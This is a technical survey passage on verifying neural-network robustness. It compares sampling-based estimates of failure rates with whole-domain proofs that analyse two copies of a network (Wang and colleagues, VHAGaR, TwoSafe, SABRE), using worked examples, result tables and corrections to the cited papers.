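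The local failure rate of a generated image is how often a random small change alters its label. The global measure is the share of images whose local failure rate is at most t. Plain sampling is impractical when t is extremely small. In about two hours, it processed 25 images with 100,000 changes each, far too few changes to detect a failure rate of 10^−10. Splitting took about 104 seconds per image, so it processed 70 images in the same time. At that speed, 18,445 images would take 22 days.

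Their faster method, ACE, runs splitting on only 60 of the images. For every image, it applies 200 random changes and records how far the correct label leads after each one. It then assumes that the lead is normally distributed and calculates how often the label would lose it. For the 60 images, it fits a straight line relating the logarithms of these estimates to those of the splitting estimates. It uses this line to correct the estimates for the remaining images.

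The analysis used 800 images and took 6,878 seconds on a desktop computer. The network, a character classifier called DCN4, had a local failure rate of at most 10^−5 on 95.0% of images, at most 10^−10 on 86.4% and at most 10^−15 on 73.5%.

Li and colleagues present this as PAC verification, which requires a result to be approximately correct with high probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, plain sampling meets this requirement if every local verdict is correct. For 800 images at 95% confidence, the error would then be at most 4.8 points. This guarantee does not apply to ACE, because ACE predicts most of the verdicts from a fitted line. Li and colleagues report that results varied little over 30 repetitions, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 2.8 points, but repetition does not reveal an error that all runs share. ACE's agreement with splitting, which gave 94.9%, 87.6% and 76.4%, is better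 evidence of its accuracy.

### Accuracy under random changes

In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) object that thresholds such as t make results hard to interpret and compare. They propose tower robustness, the probability that the network correctly labels a random point near a random input. This is the network's accuracy on randomly altered data.

A quantity like this is easy to estimate. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) finds that, for its own measure of average risk, one random change per test image is enough, because the errors average out over the images. With 10,000 test images, this takes only 10,000 runs of the network, and Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of at most 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

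Mu and Lim take a longer route. For each test image, they use an exact binomial test to decide whether the share of wrongly labelled neighbours is at most κ, with error probability α. If a share q of all images passes, their lower bound on tower robustness is

(1 − κ)(q − α)/(1 + α)

Even if every image passes, the default values κ = α = 0.1 give a bound of only 73.6%. The best bound reported for CIFAR-10, over 90.6%, must therefore come from smaller values of κ and α. Because q is estimated from 10,000 images, a strict guarantee would also have to include the sampling error in q. The longer route has the advantage that images proved safe by a deterministic verifier can count towards the same bound.

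Their argument for the exact test contains a mistake. In their example, 2 of 30 neighbours get the wrong label, and the question is whether the true error rate is at most 1%. The exact test does not support a rate that low. They say that a common approximation does, because its lower confidence limit is 1.5%. But a lower limit above 1% is evidence that the rate is higher than 1%, so the two methods agree.

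| Method | Quantity | Distribution | Samples | Network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mangal and colleagues | share of close pairs with a limited output change | chosen by the user | not evaluated | not evaluated | not evaluated |
| Webb and colleagues | failure rate near one input | uniform around the input | 300 per round (DenseNet) | about 2 million parameters | 5–15 minutes per estimate |
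| Baluta and colleagues | whether the failure rate near one input is below a limit | uniform around the input | 4,246 in their example | up to about 50 million hidden units | up to 33 minutes per image |
| Levy and colleagues | average stability of a class score | images of the class, with random changes | 100 images per class | 797,788 parameters | under 21 minutes per class |
| Li and colleagues | share of images with a low local failure rate | generated characters, with random changes | 800 images | DCN4, size not given | 115 minutes |
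| Mu and Lim | accuracy under random changes | test data, with random changes | 10,000 images, changes per image not given | six training methods, sizes not given | not given |

### Regions that are probably almost safe

Sampling can also replace the proofs in a region-based method. Marzari and colleagues, whose exact counter ran out of time on ACAS Xu, do this in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023). Their method starts with the whole domain and uses samples to estimate the range of an output that is negative exactly when the network is unsafe. It labels the region safe if the estimated range is entirely positive and unsafe if it is entirely negative. Otherwise, it splits the region and repeats the test on each piece. It leaves out pieces that are still undecided at a minimum size, so the list may miss some safe regions.

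Marzari and colleagues estimate the output ranges from random samples, whereas proved ranges would establish with certainty that every region on the list is safe. The probability in the paper's title refers to this sampling, and the guarantee concerns the share of each region that is safe. If 299 random inputs from a region are all safe, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that less than 1% of the region is unsafe.

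Suppose we test the part of the example network's domain between 0.5 and 0.75, and count label B as unsafe. Label B fills 0.4% of this interval. There is a 30% chance that 299 samples all miss it and the interval goes on the list. The statistical statement is true in that case, because less than 1% of the interval is unsafe, but the interval still contains the spike.

If each of 1,000 regions has its own 95% guarantee, up to 50 of the guarantees may be wrong on average. For 95% confidence that all of them hold, each region needs 986 clean samples instead of 299. The increase is modest because the number of samples per region grows only with the logarithm of the number of regions. However, the method still has to find the regions, which gets harder with more inputs.

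### When the distribution changes

All these guarantees apply to the distribution the samples were drawn from. If the example network receives inputs spread evenly between 0.65 and 0.75 instead of over the whole domain, the share of inputs whose label can change rises from 0.3% to 3%. In general, if no input becomes more than ten times as likely, the failure rate rises at most tenfold.

No such limit exists for inputs that the original distribution never produced. Suppose three million tests without a failure show that a car's camera system fails on fewer than one image in a million, but none of the test images shows fog. If 1% of the images on the road show fog and the system fails on all of them, its failure rate is at least 1%, or 10,000 times the bound. The statistics were correct for the original distribution, but more samples from it would not reveal the failures in fog.

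This also affects generated data. The bound of Li and colleagues would apply to characters generated by their program, but people may write differently. Levy and colleagues rely on a domain expert to supply representative images, so their calculation does not cover the most important assumption, that the images are representative. If the distribution changes, the only general remedy within these methods is to draw a new sample.

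### Attackers and random faults

An attacker deliberately changes the distribution of inputs by looking for those on which the network fails. Because adversarial examples often fill only a negligible part of the input space, Cardelli and colleagues doubt that methods based on random inputs suit safety-critical applications, which typically require a worst-case analysis. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss a counterexample that is too rare, and that against an effective attacker the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than the number of counterexamples.

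Random tests can still give some information about attacks. For each image, Baluta and colleagues found the largest distance at which the adversarial density stayed below their limit, and compared it with the distance that attacks needed to succeed. For some MNIST networks, the correlation with the C&W attack was as high as 0.98, but for one it was only 0.39. The density may therefore help to rank networks, but it is not a reliable substitute for the safe radius.

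The proportion of nearby points with the wrong label is more directly useful for randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to an input many times and returns the most common label. A few adversarial points do not change that label, however close they are to the input. A network whose nearest adversarial example is far away can therefore do worse under smoothing than one with a closer example, if the first network mislabels more of the neighbourhood.

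The main reply to the objection is that many failures are not caused by an attacker. Mangal and colleagues argue that when there is no attacker, a violation on a very unlikely input may be acceptable. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. It will almost certainly make some mistakes and is probably too large for exact verification, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to use. Baluta and colleagues point to proposed road safety standards that specify a maximum failure rate for perception systems.

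This reply is convincing for sensor noise, dirt on a lens or unusual lighting, as long as the samples include them in realistic proportions, but not for a carefully designed sticker that someone puts on a road sign.

A tester can get a partial guarantee against attacks by drawing inputs at random and checking each one with an exact verifier. If three million inputs all pass, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one input in a million has any label change within the chosen distance. This bound holds against an attacker who can alter whatever input happens to arrive, but not against one who can also choose the input, because that attacker can search for the fragile ones.

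## Proofs over the whole input domain with two copies of the network

A guarantee against an attacker who can also choose the input requires a deterministic proof over the whole domain. The proof must compare pairs of close inputs, so it analyses two copies of the network together, one for each input.

### One optimisation problem

Wang and colleagues credit the basic encoding to the 2017 Reluplex paper by Katz and colleagues. It gives one copy of a network F the input x and the other copy the input x′. A solver then finds the largest possible difference between the two outputs:

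ε = max |F(x′) − F(x)|, subject to x, x′ ∈ X and ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ

The maximum is the smallest ε for which the output is (δ, ε)-globally robust. For the example network with δ = 0.0001, the maximum is 0.1, reached with the inputs 0.6999 and 0.7. The same two-copy technique is used to verify ordinary software, where it is called self-composition. Athavale and colleagues mention that it can check security properties such as information flow.

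As in Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, an exact solver needs a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU. Two copies of a network with n ReLUs therefore need 2n variables, which have 4^n combinations. For n = 32, that is about 10^19. Solvers can discard most combinations without trying them, but the worst-case running time still grows exponentially with n.

Local verifiers avoid much of this work because most ReLUs can stay either active or inactive throughout a small neighbourhood. Over the whole domain, most ReLUs can probably switch between the two states, since one that never switched would be linear or output zero everywhere.

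### Tracking the differences

An approximate method could replace each ReLU with linear bounds, so that no yes-or-no variables remain. This works badly if the method treats the two copies separately. At x = 0.7, linear bounds over the domain [0, 1] allow the example network's output to range from about −419 to 420. The error can be different in each copy, so the bounds allow the two outputs to differ by about 839 even when the inputs are identical.

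Wang and colleagues add variables for the difference between the copies at every neuron. Let Δu be the difference between the inputs to a ReLU in the two copies, and Δv the difference between its outputs. A ReLU never decreases, and its output never rises faster than its input, so Δv always lies between 0 and Δu. If Δu is between −m and m, then

(Δu − m)/2 ≤ Δv ≤ (Δu + m)/2

These bounds are linear and depend on the distance between the two inputs rather than on the size of the domain. For the example network with δ = 0.0001, they give an upper bound of 0.2 on the output difference, twice the true value.

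The method also divides the network into overlapping groups of a few layers. It computes the range of each neuron and of its difference variable, then uses these ranges as limits for later layers. This keeps each optimisation problem small, and the number of problems grows linearly with the number of neurons. To tighten the bounds, the method keeps a limited number of ReLUs in exact form, choosing those with the loosest linear bounds.

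### A worked example

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, a and b, each between −1 and 1:

p = relu(a + 0.5b)

q = relu(−0.5a + b)

output = relu(p − q)

Each input may change by up to 0.1. The input (0.5, 0.5) gives p = 0.75, q = 0.25 and an output of 0.5, while (0.6, 0.4) gives p = 0.8, q = 0.1 and an output of 0.7. The outputs differ by 0.2, which is the largest difference possible, so the exact range of the output difference is ±0.2.

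| Method | Range of the output difference |
|---|---|
| Exact | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Copies separate, network divided | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| Copies separate, linear bounds | −2.85 to 1.5 |
| Copies linked, network divided | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| Copies linked, linear bounds | −0.275 to 0.275 |

The ±0.275 comes from applying the bounds on Δv twice. Let Δu and Δw be the changes in the inputs to the ReLUs for p and q. Each is at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15 in size, so

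Δp − Δq ≤ (Δu + 0.15)/2 − (Δw − 0.15)/2 = 0.15 + (Δu − Δw)/2

Since Δu − Δw = 1.5Δa − 0.5Δb, which is at most 0.2, p − q can rise by at most 0.25. Wang and colleagues use a range of ±0.3 for the input to the last ReLU, so the output can rise by at most (0.25 + 0.3)/2 = 0.275.

The reported range of −2.85 to 1.5 seems to be a mistake, because Wang and colleagues also report that each copy's output lies between 0 and 1.44 under linear bounds, so the two outputs cannot differ by more than 1.44. Solving their linear program gives a range of about ±1.34. Linking the copies therefore makes the bound about five times tighter in this example, instead of the eight times their figures imply.

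### Results for up to 5,824 neurons

Wang and colleagues tested small networks that predict a car's fuel consumption, with δ = 0.001, and larger ones trained on MNIST, with δ = 2/255. When no exact value was available, they ran an attack on every item in the dataset to get a lower bound on ε. The MNIST rows below show one of the two outputs they report for each network.

| Hidden neurons | Reluplex | Exact MILP | Wang and colleagues | Exact ε, or lower bound | Proved upper bound |
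|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.0583 | 0.0657 |
| 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | 0.0653 |
| 32 | over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | 0.0673 |
| 64 | over 24 h | over 24 h | 50 s | at least 0.0452 | 0.0731 |
| 1,416 (MNIST) | – | – | 4.8 h | at least 0.347 | 0.578 |
| 5,824 (MNIST) | – | – | 3.5 h | at least 0.519 | 1.521 |

(The caption in the paper lists the two exact methods in the opposite order from the column symbols. The symbols suggest that the slower one is Reluplex.)

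Wang and colleagues say their method can certify networks with more than 5,000 neurons in 5 hours, while exact methods cannot certify more than 64 neurons in a day. This slightly overstates what the exact methods achieved, since both failed at 64 neurons and the largest network either one solved had 32.

The proved bounds are 13% to 40% above the exact values on the four smallest networks. On the largest network, the bound is almost three times the value the attack found, and the true value could be anywhere between the two. Computation time does not rise steadily with network size, probably because each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few neurons in the layer before.

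### A proof for a cruise controller

Wang and colleagues also used their method to verify a simulated car that follows another car. A network estimates the distance to the car in front from small camera images. They calculated that the system stays safe if this estimate is wrong by at most 0.14. The network's ordinary error was at most 0.0730, and they proved that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 adds at most 0.0568. The total error is therefore at most 0.1298, which is within the limit.

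However, only the 0.0568 is proved for every input. The 0.0730 is the largest error on a dataset, and Wang and colleagues estimated the errors in their model of the car's motion from simulations. The safety claim therefore depends partly on samples. An image outside the dataset with an ordinary error above 0.0832 would take the total over the limit.

In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with attacks on the images, the error never exceeded 0.14 when pixels could change by 2/255. At 5/255, it sometimes exceeded 0.14, but the car stayed safe. At 10/255, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

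### Proofs about labels

A bound on how much the outputs change is not always enough to tell whether the label can change. For the largest MNIST network, the bounds on the two reported outputs are 1.521 and 1.175. If these outputs belong to the two highest-scoring labels, the bounds guarantee that their order stays the same only when one leads by more than 2.696, the sum of the two bounds. Wang and colleagues do not report how many images have such a lead.

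The bound can also overstate the risk that a label changes, because the largest output change may occur where no label is close to changing. Suppose a label's lead over the others rises slowly from 0 to 10 and then steeply from 10 to 1,000. The steep part makes ε large, but a small input change there never alters the label.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore optimise the confidence directly. Their verifier, VHAGaR, searches for the largest lead a label can have in the first copy while the second copy gives a different label. Every input with a greater lead keeps its label. For the example network and δ = 0.0001, this largest lead is 0.1. An input with h = 0.6 has label B with a lead of 0.1, and a change of 0.0001 can lower h to 0.5 and change the label to A.

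Like Ruan and colleagues' search, VHAGaR is an anytime method. Finding a pair of inputs with different labels gives a lower bound on the required confidence, and the solver's proof gives an upper bound. To speed up the search, VHAGaR first runs an attack that looks for fragile inputs anywhere in the domain instead of starting from a given image. It also uses relationships between the two copies. For example, if the permitted change blackens a small square, a first-layer neuron that receives no pixel from the square has the same value in both copies.

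One MNIST test measured how confident a network must be that an image is a "2" to guarantee that a black 3 × 3 square in the centre never changes the classification to "3". VHAGaR computed this threshold exactly within three hours. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, left a gap of 86.6 between its lower and upper bounds. Sampling gave only a lower bound, a third of the true value.

Across MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average gap was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. These gaps are in units of the network's scores, so whether 1.9 is small depends on the network. VHAGaR's lower bounds were 9.2 times higher than those from sampling a dataset and 25.6 times higher than those from random inputs, because the samples missed inputs that the network classified much more confidently but whose label could still change.

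### Confidence as a probability

Athavale and colleagues (2024) measure confidence after softmax, so a verifier also has to handle exponentials. They added a piecewise linear approximation of softmax to Marabou and ran the verifier on two copies of the network. A binary search then finds the lowest confidence level at which Marabou can prove robustness.

The largest network in that evaluation had 15 ReLUs. The approximation also became less accurate with more labels. Athavale and colleagues (2026) report that its error reached 0.40 for networks with five outputs, which is very large for a quantity between 0 and 1. This error led the older tool to report false counterexamples.

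The 2026 paper avoids approximating softmax by using a simpler condition. If label i has score z_i and confidence above τ, then

1 / (1 + Σ e^(z_j − z_i)) > τ

where the sum runs over the other labels. Each term of the sum must then be below (1 − τ)/τ, so label i leads every other label by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)). For τ = 0.9, this lead is about 2.2.

With two labels, the condition is equivalent to confidence above τ. With more than two, some less confident inputs also satisfy it. For example, a label that leads each of four others by 2.2 has a confidence of only 69%. The verifier therefore checks more inputs than the definition requires, so a proof can fail even when the network meets the definition, but any proof that succeeds is still valid.

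### Differential zonotopes

The new verifier, TwoSafe, represents sets of inputs as zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a centre and several fixed steps, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. For a single input between 0 and 1 that may change by up to 0.1, TwoSafe uses

x = 0.5 + 0.45·e₁ + 0.05·e₂

x′ = 0.5 + 0.45·e₁ + 0.05·e₃

x − x′ = 0.05·e₂ − 0.05·e₃

The shared number e₁ keeps the two inputs close, while e₂ and e₃ let them differ. Athavale and colleagues checked with the proof assistant Isabelle that these formulas produce exactly the pairs in [0, 1] that are at most 0.1 apart.

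Two simpler ways to define the inputs x and x′ fail. If both were 0.5 + 0.5·e₁, the proof would cover only identical inputs. If x′ were x plus a separate change between −0.1 and 0.1, x′ could range from −0.1 to 1.1, and the verifier might report a counterexample outside the domain.

TwoSafe passes the zonotopes for x, x′ and their difference through the network together. For each pair of different labels, a linear program then checks whether the first copy could give one label and the second copy the other, both with enough confidence. If this is impossible for every pair of labels, the network is robust.

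If the result is inconclusive, TwoSafe splits the problem. It can halve the range of e₁, which gives two overlapping pieces of the input range, 0 to 0.55 and 0.45 to 1. Every pair of inputs at most 0.1 apart lies in at least one of them. Cutting the input range itself in half for both copies would miss pairs on opposite sides of the cut, such as 0.49 and 0.51. MathWorks used 32 overlapping grids to avoid missing such pairs.

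Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe with a two-hour limit per run. The table shows some of the results. LHC is a network for classifying particles at CERN, and HAR recognises human activities from wearable sensors.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Input change | Confidence | One-sided property | Symmetric property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.7 | timed out | timed out |
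| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | timed out | proved, 58 s |
| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved, 0.7 s | proved, 38 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | timed out | proved, 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved, 1.4 s | proved, 11 s |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | ran out of memory | counterexample, 11 s |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.8 | timed out | timed out |
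| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | timed out | proved, 11 s |

Over all 20 combinations of network, input change and confidence, TwoSafe left the one-sided property undecided in eight cases and the symmetric property in four. The counterexample to the symmetric property for HAR at confidence 0.6 settles one of the eight, because it is a pair of close inputs with different labels, both confident, and so violates the one-sided property too. A proof of the one-sided property also proves the symmetric one, so running the one-sided check first would have settled both in 0.7 seconds instead of 38 for LHC at confidence 0.9.

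Size alone does not explain which networks are difficult to verify. HAR has the most inputs and ReLUs, but TwoSafe proved HAR's properties without splitting, while it needed between 2,838 and 168,798 splits for the symmetric property on ACAS Xu. HAR was trained with a penalty on large weights, which seems to help verification, and approximation errors can build up across ACAS Xu's six hidden layers.

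### Splitting on differences

SABRE, a verifier by Fukuda and colleagues, also bounds output changes and improves on the linear bounds of Wang and colleagues. Those bounds are loosest when a ReLU has the same input in both copies. Its outputs must then be equal, but the bounds allow them to differ by up to m/2. SABRE splits on whether the input difference Δu is positive or negative. If it is positive, the output difference Δv lies between 0 and Δu, so the bounds don't need the extra m/2.

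One such split is enough to make the two-input example exact. If Δu is positive, then Δp ≤ Δu, and

Δp − Δq ≤ Δu − (Δw − 0.15)/2 = 1.25Δa + 0.075 ≤ 0.2

If Δu is negative, p cannot rise, and a similar calculation gives at most 0.1375. The upper bound on the output difference is therefore 0.2, and swapping the two copies gives a lower bound of −0.2.

Splitting on signs does not always make the bound exact. In the example network, the three ReLU inputs change by the same amount, but the bounds allow their outputs to change by different amounts. Splitting on all three signs leaves the bound at 0.2, while the true value is 0.1. SABRE is therefore incomplete. Splitting on whether a ReLU is active removes this error, but Fukuda and colleagues found that it usually made slower progress.

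The evaluation of SABRE covered 817 problems. It ran RaVeN, an earlier verifier that does not split, on each problem first and used SABRE only if RaVeN failed. GTSRB is a collection of traffic sign photographs.

| Network | Neurons | Problems | Time limit | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 7 min | 42 | 67 | 121 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 10 min | 31 | 54 | 71 |
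| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 10 min | 23 | 27 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 30–120 min | 10 | 23 | 125 |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 30–120 min | 9 | 33 | 75 |

SABRE nearly tripled the number of solved problems, from 115 to 319, but 498 (61%) remained unsolved. On ACAS Xu it added 67 solutions, compared with 9 and 12 for two methods that split individual ReLUs. On CIFAR-10 those two methods added more, 28 and 31 against SABRE's 23. Their advantage came from the smallest input change, 1/256, and SABRE solved more problems than either of them at 3/256. Fukuda and colleagues point out that far more ReLUs can switch in the CIFAR-10 network than in the other convolutional networks, so each split on a difference helps less.

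### Training a network to have a proof

Another approach avoids the need for a solver by training the network with a rejection rule like the one Leino and Fredrikson used for ACAS Xu. If the lead of one label over another can change by at most K per unit of input change, the rule rejects any input whose top label leads by Kδ or less. A change of up to δ can then turn an accepted label into a rejection, but not into a different label. This guarantee holds over the whole domain and requires only a valid K.

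In their 2024 paper, Athavale and colleagues describe an earlier definition of global robustness built on this idea. The definition adds a class, written ⊥, for inputs whose two highest probabilities are too close, and uses the network's Lipschitz constants to set the threshold.

The rule is of little use if K is large. With K = 1000 and δ = 0.0001, it rejects 0.04% of the example network's domain. At δ = 0.0005, it requires a lead of more than 0.5, which no input has, so it rejects everything, including the long flat part where the label is stable. If K is set to the product of the matrix norms, 4,243, the rule rejects every input at a δ of only about 0.00012. Training therefore has to keep K small while separating the labels by a large lead.

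This can reduce accuracy. If the network accepts two inputs and gives them different labels, the lead of one label over the other must change by more than 2Kδ between them, so the inputs are more than 2δ apart. If inputs closer than that have different correct labels, the network has to reject some of them or get them wrong. The MNIST test images are all more than 0.2 apart, so this limit does not affect accuracy on them at δ = 0.1. Any loss of accuracy there must come from the training or from a loose value of K.

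Casadio and colleagues showed with a clothing classifier that a Lipschitz constraint alone is not enough to keep labels stable. TwoSafe and SABRE, like DeepSafe, can analyse an existing network without retraining it. Neither 2026 paper compares its results with networks trained under a Lipschitz constraint, so it is unclear which approach gives the stronger guarantee at the same accuracy.

### Where the proofs stop

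"Global" refers to very different domains in the two 2026 papers. TwoSafe's proofs for LHC and HAR cover the full range of every input, but its proofs for ACAS Xu cover only scaled distances from 0.6 to 0.68 and an interval of 0.05 for each speed. With the usual scaling, in which each input has a range of about 1, this is roughly 0.02% of the domain. The ACAS Xu proofs may also be vacuous, since no input in this region is known to reach the required confidence.

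SABRE's largest networks have more neurons, but each of its image problems covers only a box around one image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, no pixel may differ from the original by more than 12/256, and the two inputs being compared may be at most 3/256 apart. For MNIST, such a box fills at most 10^−806 of the domain. The proof still covers more than local robustness at the central image, because it compares every pair of inputs in the box that are within 3/256 of each other.

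Another experiment by Fukuda and colleagues suggests why larger domains are so hard. They took 45 problems and let only some of the input dimensions vary. The ReLU counts cover both copies of a network with 1,034 neurons.

| Share of inputs that vary | ReLUs that can switch, out of 2,068 | Problems solved by SABRE, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 17 | 41 |
| 25% | 36 | 40 |
| 50% | 83 | 35 |
| 100% | 406 | 24 |

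Going from half of the inputs to all of them made nearly five times as many ReLUs uncertain, but four fifths of all ReLUs were still fixed because the boxes were small.

In the two 2026 papers, the largest network with a whole-domain proof about labels is HAR, which has 500 ReLUs. Its proofs allow each input to change by at most 1/200 of its range. For changes of that size, they require a confidence of at least 0.9 for the symmetric property and 0.99 for the one-sided property. Neither paper proves anything about the whole domain of an image classifier. In 2022, Wang and colleagues proved whole-domain results for MNIST networks with up to 5,824 neurons, but only about output changes.
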